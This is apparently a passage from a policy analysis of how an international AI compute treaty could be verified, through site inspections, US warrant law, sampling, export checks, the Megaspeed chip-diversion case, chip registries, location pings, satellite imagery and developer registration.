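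Giving a day's notice of an inspection is riskier with chips than with nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium leave traces that inspectors can detect in dust after the material is gone, but a removed server leaves only an empty space in a rack. If ten teams each removed two servers an hour, they could take out 480 servers in 24 hours, or 3,840 chips at eight chips per server. That would be less than 4% of the chips at a site with 100,000, but nearly all of them at a site with 4,000. Inspections of small sites would need shorter notice than inspections of large ones, or cameras already in place.

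The Additional Protocol also limits inspectors, who can't use complementary access to routinely check everything a state has declared. The state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, keep the site safe or prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons. For example, it might cover a machine or keep inspectors to an agreed route. These arrangements must still let the IAEA obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

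The United States accepted its Additional Protocol with a further exception that lets it refuse access to activities of direct national security significance. American cloud companies run computing for the military and intelligence agencies, so the same exception in a compute treaty could close parts of some large data centers to inspectors.

### Warrants in the United States

A government that signs a treaty still needs a lawful way to get inspectors into a private company's facilities. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that a fire inspector needed a warrant to enter a locked commercial warehouse without the owner's consent.

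Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), which concerned workplace safety inspections, the court held that officials can get one without evidence against the business if they show that they chose it under a neutral plan. Random selection from a register of data centers would be such a plan, and it also makes statistical sense.

Officials may not need a warrant to inspect businesses in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels. Data centers would probably not qualify either, because they have no comparable history of regulation.

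The *Patel* case is also relevant to tenant lists. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The court struck this down because hotels could be penalized for refusing before a neutral official had a chance to review the demand. An inspector who asked a cloud company for its customer list on the spot might face the same problem. The company could instead send the list in advance as part of a regular declaration.

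Congress set a procedure for international inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government first asks the owner or operator for consent. If the company refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant and explain to the judge why the treaty covers the site and how it was selected. Another country can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere at short notice. For these, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A 2006 law on the Additional Protocol requires consent or an administrative warrant for IAEA access to private locations.

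The Constitution is therefore not a serious obstacle to routine visits to declared data centers, although a refusal could delay inspectors by a day or more while officials went to court. Getting legal access to undeclared sites is more difficult. If Congress copied the chemical procedure, inspectors could enter a declared site with no evidence against it, but would need strong evidence to enter a warehouse suspected of hiding chips.

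Licensing could make it easier for inspectors to enter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating American nuclear power plant, and the operators accept this as part of being licensed. Scher and colleagues point to meat production, where slaughter can't go ahead without federal inspection staff on site. Congress could make inspection a condition of running a large AI cluster, but companies might challenge this in court because a cluster, unlike a slaughterhouse or reactor, holds thousands of other businesses' data.

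### Trade secrets and other people's data

A data center's owner may regard its cooling system, cabling and number of chips as trade secrets. Its customers also keep secrets there, including trained models, which a thief could copy without removing any chips.

Inspectors can do much of their work without seeing any customer data. Reading serial numbers and pointing a camera at a loading door reveal nothing about the jobs the chips are running. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections list further protections, such as covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a random share of the buildings to enter instead of entering all of them. Most of these would transfer easily to data centers, but logging off the computers would shut down the business.

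The cable connections listed in the draft treaty's register are harder to check, because inspectors would have to examine the network design, which is among the things a company would most like to hide. They could trace a random selection of cables with the operator's staff present and leave all notes and photographs in the building. That would check the declared layout without giving anyone a full copy of it.

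Wasil and colleagues propose similar limits on checks of how a data center is used. Inspectors would have enough access to rule out an unauthorized training run, but not enough to see exactly what the customer is doing. American law would encourage this approach. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what cloud providers may disclose to the government about their customers' stored data, so inspectors would need separate legal authority to search the data itself.

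Shared buildings complicate even the hardware check. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord couldn't consent to a police search of a tenant's house. A court would probably treat a locked cage in a colocation building the same way. If five companies each had a cage, the inspectors might need five consents or warrants, and the operator would have to keep them from seeing one company's equipment on the way to another's. The first company to hear of the visit might also warn the rest.

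### How many sites to visit

An inspectorate that can't visit every site can choose some at random. If k of N declared sites are in breach and inspectors visit n of them, then

chance of reaching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With 1,300 declared sites, close to the number on the IAEA's list, the visits needed for a 90% chance are:

| Sites in breach | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 58 |
| 13 | 210 |
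| 5 | 480 |
| 1 | 1,170 |

Random visits are likely to reveal widespread cheating but can easily miss a single site in breach. An AI inspectorate making 210 visits a year, the number the OPCW plans for 2026, would probably reach at least one of 13 sites in breach each year, but would have only a 16% chance of reaching a particular site. With a new random selection each year, it would need about 13 years for a 90% chance of reaching that site. Achieving the same chance in one year would take 1,170 visits, which would cost €71 million at the IAEA's average cost.

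The table assumes that inspectors always recognize a breach when they visit. If they missed half of the breaches, they would need about 420 visits to have a 90% chance of detecting at least one of 13. If only one site were in breach, visiting all 1,300 would give them a 50% chance of detecting it. The assumption is reasonable for missing chips, if inspectors check a large enough sample, but not for a training run that ended a month earlier.

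Random selection also gives every site the same chance of inspection, although a breach at the largest could matter far more than one at the smallest. An inspectorate could visit every large site and sample the rest. The sample would include only declared sites, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as satellite images, to find undeclared ones.

### American checks abroad

The United States already inspects some foreign data centers. After American companies export controlled goods, officials from the Commerce Department's BIS can do an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer promised they would be. In the early 2020s, BIS had about a dozen export-control officers stationed abroad and completed a little over 1,000 checks a year. These covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to electronics, so 210 visits to data centers would have taken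 up about a fifth of a year's checks.

End-use checks also depend on the host government's cooperation, and goods can cross another border before anyone looks for them. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister said that servers probably containing Nvidia chips had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but that officials weren't certain whether they had stayed there (Fortune, 2025). Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information.

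Even a successful inspection may prove little. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases added up to nearly 300,000. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled compute had not appeared in any public case, but at the low end of the interval, nearly all of it could have.

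### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that was one of Nvidia's larger customers. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

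Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had recorded equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 when it visited Megaspeed's sites. That left about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports, unaccounted for. Epoch AI, which quotes these figures, treats the gap as an unproven allegation and allows that Megaspeed may have diverted no chips. Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion.

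Imports might exceed the number of chips on site for innocent reasons, such as some chips being in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody visited. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes a late-2024 visit to a Malaysian site where American officials reportedly found servers still in their crates, though they should have been running. Crated servers are suspicious if the buyer has said they are in use, but millions of chips around the world are awaiting installation at any time.

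In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, so American firms need a license to supply them. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that officials usually refuse such licenses. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), and did not state that diversion had occurred. After an investigation of about two years, at least one on-site check and a count by the manufacturer, the public record still doesn't establish where the 50,000 chips are.

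With a register of serial numbers, investigators could have listed the missing chips and asked Megaspeed where each one was. The case also shows why inspectors need a figure from outside the site. Nvidia's count of 86,000 chips looked odd only when compared with the import records. If Megaspeed had declared 86,000, an inspector who checked the site against the declaration alone would have found it correct.

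Even the list of places to visit changed during the investigation. In early 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord told its lenders that another cloud company, Zenplayer, would take over the power capacity reserved for Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed has a complicated web of owners, some of whom may have ties to China. It recommends meaningful checks on buyers after a sale as well as before.

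### Large sites and shared sites

Some researchers think inspection will be manageable because advanced AI needs so much equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that advanced AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", and that international oversight could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. Belfield also finds the AI chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on an international list of nuclear-related exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes regular reports on how the largest data centers are used, with inspections to confirm them later.

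Belfield acknowledges that his argument would weaken if developers learned to train models across many locations or needed much less compute. Scher and Thiergart take this possibility more seriously. They expect that a country breaking a treaty would avoid the most visible sites and might combine several data centers with about 5,000 chips each. From a distance, these sites are hard to tell from other data centers. They think searching might work for secret sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward.

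Both arguments can be right, for sites of different sizes. An inspectorate that makes 210 visits a year could use 120 of them to visit each of the roughly 30 sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents every quarter. These sites are hard to empty at a day's notice, and a single company often owns the chips and runs them. The remaining 90 visits would have to cover about 1,270 smaller sites, so each site would have a 7% chance of a visit in any year. A tenant could install several thousand chips in a shared building, use them for six months and move out, probably without being inspected.

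## Can fewer declarants or other sources of information make up for the difference?

If inspectors could visit only a few of the smaller sites each year, a treaty body would depend heavily on declarations from the operators of the rest. It could depend on them less by asking fewer sites for full declarations, or by getting information from other sources, such as the chip manufacturer.

### Full declarations from large sites only

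Under a tiered system, large sites would file the whole register every 90 days. Small sites would send a short yearly notice with their address, the operator's name and the number of chips, much as small holders of nuclear material use simpler forms under Euratom. Baker and colleagues would leave small sites out, so that oversight of large-scale AI doesn't intrude on anyone else.

The table uses the earlier rough formula for site sizes with the September total of 32 million H100-equivalents. The last column shows how long a site exactly at the threshold would take to perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

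| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites above it | Share of AI compute | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 42% | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 250 | 60% | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 76% | 12 days |
| 100 | 19,000 | 90% | 4 months |
| 16 | 100,000 | 100% | 2 years |

Full registers from only 250 sites would give the treaty body details of about 60% of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues fitted a similar curve to data on AI supercomputers and concluded, more optimistically, that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips. They may be right, because any large sites that Epoch AI has missed would raise the 60% figure.

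Whether that coverage is enough depends on what the treaty bans. Under the draft treaty, a site just below 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a banned training run in little more than a day. If the limit on training runs were 10^26 operations, the same site would need almost four months, and a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years. A treaty aimed only at the largest models could therefore use a much higher threshold for declaring sites.

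A high threshold also gives companies a reason to split their chips. Eleven sites with 9,100 H100-equivalents each would hold 100,000 in total, yet none would have to file a full register. The yearly notices would help, because officials would see eleven sites of nearly the same size under one operator's name. The treaty could also apply the threshold to a company's total, so that any company running more than 10,000 H100-equivalents had to file full registers for all its sites. A company could then no longer avoid the registers by splitting its chips openly, but it could still divide them among several firms with hidden owners.

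Tiers do little about turnover, and growth would slowly undo them. If every site's capacity grew 2.5-fold in a year, the number above 10,000 would rise from 250 to about 600. Better training methods would add to the problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what developers could build, the treaty body would have to cut its threshold to about 3,300 after one year. About 1,700 sites would then exceed it, which is more than the IAEA's whole list. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research on training methods, a restriction that would be at least as hard to enforce as a register.

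### Moving chips into fewer buildings

Scher and colleagues would also reduce the number of sites directly. Their draft bars states from keeping AI chips in more places than can feasibly be monitored, and lets the technical body require a state to consolidate further. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

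Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, once their operators installed cameras, seals and other security equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a shared, monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest relying on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to personal property as well as land, including raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). An order to move a server might not count as a taking if the owner kept the server and could still use it. Scher and colleagues would avoid some disputes by offering incentives, such as cheap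 electricity for owners who move their chips voluntarily, or by having the government buy the chips.

The formula for site sizes gives about 7.5 million H100-equivalents in clusters of fewer than 1,000, spread over around 100,000 sites. Housing them would take about 6,500 megawatts if they were all B300s, or 65 new data centers of 100 megawatts, which would cost $74 billion at JLL's average construction cost. Older chips would need more power and space. Buying the chips would cost up to $230 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, although newer chips are cheaper for the same computing. These figures depend on the weakest part of the formula, but even a third of the cost would far exceed the cost of any inspectorate considered so far.

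The move would also burden owners. If it left a university without its 100 H100s for two weeks, renting replacements at $2 an hour each would cost about $67,000. A hospital that keeps its own servers so that patient records never leave the building would lose that protection.

The timetable is also doubtful. Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Building 65 data centers would also take longer than 120 days.

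Consolidation would do more than any other remedy to simplify ownership. The operator of a shared facility would keep one set of records for all the owners' chips, as an enrichment plant does for its customers' uranium. New chips could go straight from the factory to the same few sites, which would make turnover easier to follow. One danger is that a government that broke the treaty would already have thousands of chips in one place. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because other countries could watch or disable a few large facilities more easily than many small ones.

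### Records from chip makers

A chip registry would be a database that recorded every AI chip at the factory and was updated whenever a chip was sold or moved. The draft treaty would require monitoring of AI chips from fabrication until they were installed in a declared cluster. Any factory where such monitoring wasn't possible would have to stop making AI chips.

Others have proposed registries or similar records to enforce American export controls. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that companies notify the government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends combining a central registry with technical checks on where chips are.

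The main attraction is that few companies would have to report. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s. One file from Broadcom would have covered as much new compute as 200 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. It would also have shown the number and type of chips without relying on data center operators.

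Rapid growth makes periodic declarations go out of date, but it would help a new registry. If the stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a registry that lists only chips made from today would cover 60% of all compute after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. The 36 million H100-equivalents that already exist would still be there, minus those that had failed. To cover them, the registry would need past sales records from chip designers and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

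Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. A registry that was 97% complete could therefore still miss enough chips to fill 66 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. If all 660,000 were in a single cluster, they would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 25 minutes.

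Two cases account for about 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One involves Megaspeed, and the other servers that Supermicro sold to another company. In both, the chips were allegedly diverted after what looked like an ordinary sale, so a list of first buyers would have shown nothing wrong. The registry would have to record every later transfer, and someone would have to check that the chips were at their registered locations.

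National or world totals of compute are too imprecise to detect smuggling with. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its estimate of the world's compute by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the central estimate for smuggling. Customs records can sometimes reveal more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since even honest chemical traders often produce mismatched records, but investigators could start from it. With a registry, they could look for particular serial numbers.

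A treaty registry would need the cooperation of rival chip industries. Data from Nvidia and Google would not cover Huawei's chips, so China would have to open its factories to monitoring. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

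IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking a chip's location, its user and its use. A registry helps with checking location and can name the owner, but even a complete one would not list a customer who rents the chip for a month.

### American bills on chip location

Congress may soon require part of what a registry would need. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software that reports a chip's location or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman,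 a blogger without legal training, objects that the audits could be announced in advance.

Chip companies' public and private statements about whether this is feasible reportedly differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, and Foster had nothing in writing.

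In November, senators were considering adding the act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills, presumably the same ones, and that the text was due within days. As of December 5, neither the defense bill nor the chip measures had become law.

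If the Chip Security Act passes, it will cover only chips abroad. Most of the largest known AI sites are in the United States, so their owners would have no new duty. The American government would receive the information and might not share it with a treaty body or the countries where the chips are.

### Automatic reports from chips and sites

The best-developed form of automatic reporting is a location check based on a "ping", a short message that a chip has to answer. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign with its secret key and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

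Pings from several servers can often show which country or region a chip is in, but not which of two neighboring buildings. They could reveal that a chip declared in Norway had left Europe, but an inspector would still have to confirm its address.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that a working system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is a small fraction of what the IAEA spends on verification. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had put the cost lower, at under $1 million for setup and several years of operation.

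*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. CSET still prefers pings to video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail in their chips, and expects pings to become cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. It recommends using pings to produce leads and sending inspectors to follow up. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changed hands.

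The system could produce too many leads to investigate, because chips also fail to respond when they are broken, switched off or still in a crate. If this happened to 1% of 10 million chips on a given day, the system would flag 100,000 of them, while the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verifications in a year. Officials would have to ignore brief failures to respond and look for large groups of chips that stopped responding at the same time.

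The other weakness is security, because someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests. Existing chips would also need a software update, which owners can decline to install. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the update with security fixes that owners want. They would still use the reports only as supporting evidence if a government were determined to cheat.

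Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little unless we know who is using it. The H100 demonstration and the cost estimates weaken the first objection, but the second still holds. A chip in Singapore could be used by an American company or by a customer with hidden ties to China, and the ping would return the same result.

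To learn what chips are doing, a treaty body would need equipment that monitors them. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors, devices that intercept the data between chips, and security features inside the chip that would record its activity. All three still need research and testing. Scher and colleagues expect that developing chip security features strong enough for a treaty will take another two to five years. Adapting existing chips would then take one or two more years, if officials were already tracking them. For the near term, Baker and colleagues see more promise in whistleblower programs and interviews with staff, which need no new technology. Their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the people behind it.

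Automatic reporting would help with turnover more than the other remedies. When capacity doubles every nine months, a register that is three months old omits 21% of current capacity, but one updated weekly would never omit more than about 2%. This assumes that new chips start reporting as soon as they are switched on, which chip makers could build in. Without automatic reporting, a treaty body could hardly expect thousands of companies to file paperwork every week.

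### Satellite images and public records

Someone has to look for undeclared sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what ordinary satellite photographs can show, using one data center under construction and one in operation.

The first was a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A photograph taken that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel seems to have been nearly finished only in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Someone checking a declaration could likewise use photographs to see whether a site was as far along as its owner claimed.

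The second was Colossus 1 in Memphis. Photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines there in April 2025, although the company had permission for only 15. By October, satellite images showed 12. The electricity supply was harder to measure from above. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. With a range that wide, only a very large discrepancy in a declaration would be noticeable.

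The photographs can't show chips and, the Federation of American Scientists concludes, are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Even a very large data center may look like a warehouse. The study dealt mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A 50-megawatt site with B300 chips supports about 57,500 H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips by using secret sources and heat-sensing satellites as well as photographs. But newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity, which leaves less to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 14 megawatts, while one with the same capacity in B300s uses about 9 megawatts.

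Public records such as permits narrow the search for data centers. Epoch AI has combined them with satellite images to find sites with about 46% of the world's AI compute, though few of these sites are in China. This is impressive for a research institute without legal powers, but many of the owners had announced their sites, and a country hiding a data center would not publish a permit for it.

Watching known sites is also cheaper than searching for unknown ones. Photographing each of the 250 largest sites monthly would take 3,000 images a year, close to the number the IAEA bought in 2025. At $1,000 each, the images would cost $3 million a year. Photographing all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost $144 million at the lowest commercial price of about $15 per square kilometer, and analysts would then have to examine the whole area.

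### Registering developers

A government could also ask companies that build AI models to register, wherever their chips are. New York is doing this under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that registration has opened for large developers, and that those with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

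A list of developers is short and stays accurate for longer than a list of sites. Anthropic's name and legal address stayed the same when it rented Colossus 1. Unlike a landlord or chip maker, a developer also knows what its models are for.

But a register of developers would leave out most AI compute. A revenue threshold would also miss a government laboratory, or a well-funded company that hadn't sold anything yet. The register would be more useful for a treaty if developers had to list the sites where they rented large numbers of chips. Officials could then compare those lists with the tenants that data center operators reported. A developer training a banned model in secret would leave the site off its list, and the operator might be the only one who could expose it.

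### What each remedy assumes

Belfield and others who think AI compute is manageable point out that few companies can make the chips and that the most advanced models need enormous sites. Those who doubt the nuclear model can work cite private owners, layers of tenants and constant growth. The remedies depend on these points to different degrees.

| Remedy | Assumption | What could undermine it |
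|---|---|---|
| Full declarations from large sites only | Dangerous training needs a large site | More efficient training, or work split among sites |
| Consolidation | Governments can make private owners move their chips | Lawsuits, cost or hidden clusters |
| Chip registry | A few companies make nearly all AI chips | Chip makers outside the treaty, or unrecorded resales |
| Automatic reporting | Chip makers cooperate and the keys stay secret | Extracted keys or refused updates |
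| Satellite search | Large sites are visible and distinctive | Smaller sites or reused buildings |
| Register of developers | Few organizations train advanced models | Secret projects or cheaper training |

The assumption about large sites looks the weaker of the two. If the computing needed for a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. The supply chain should change more slowly, because a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. A registry would also work the same way for a chip in a university as for one in Colossus 2. It therefore seems the most worthwhile of these remedies, provided China's chip makers take part.

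Private ownership is a serious obstacle to consolidation, because consolidation affects every small owner's property. It is a much smaller obstacle to a registry, which needs records mainly from chip makers and sellers. Fast growth in compute makes a fixed size threshold obsolete, but it also helps a registry that begins with new chips cover most of the world's compute within two years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, that registry would take four years to cover 75%, so past sales records would matter much more.
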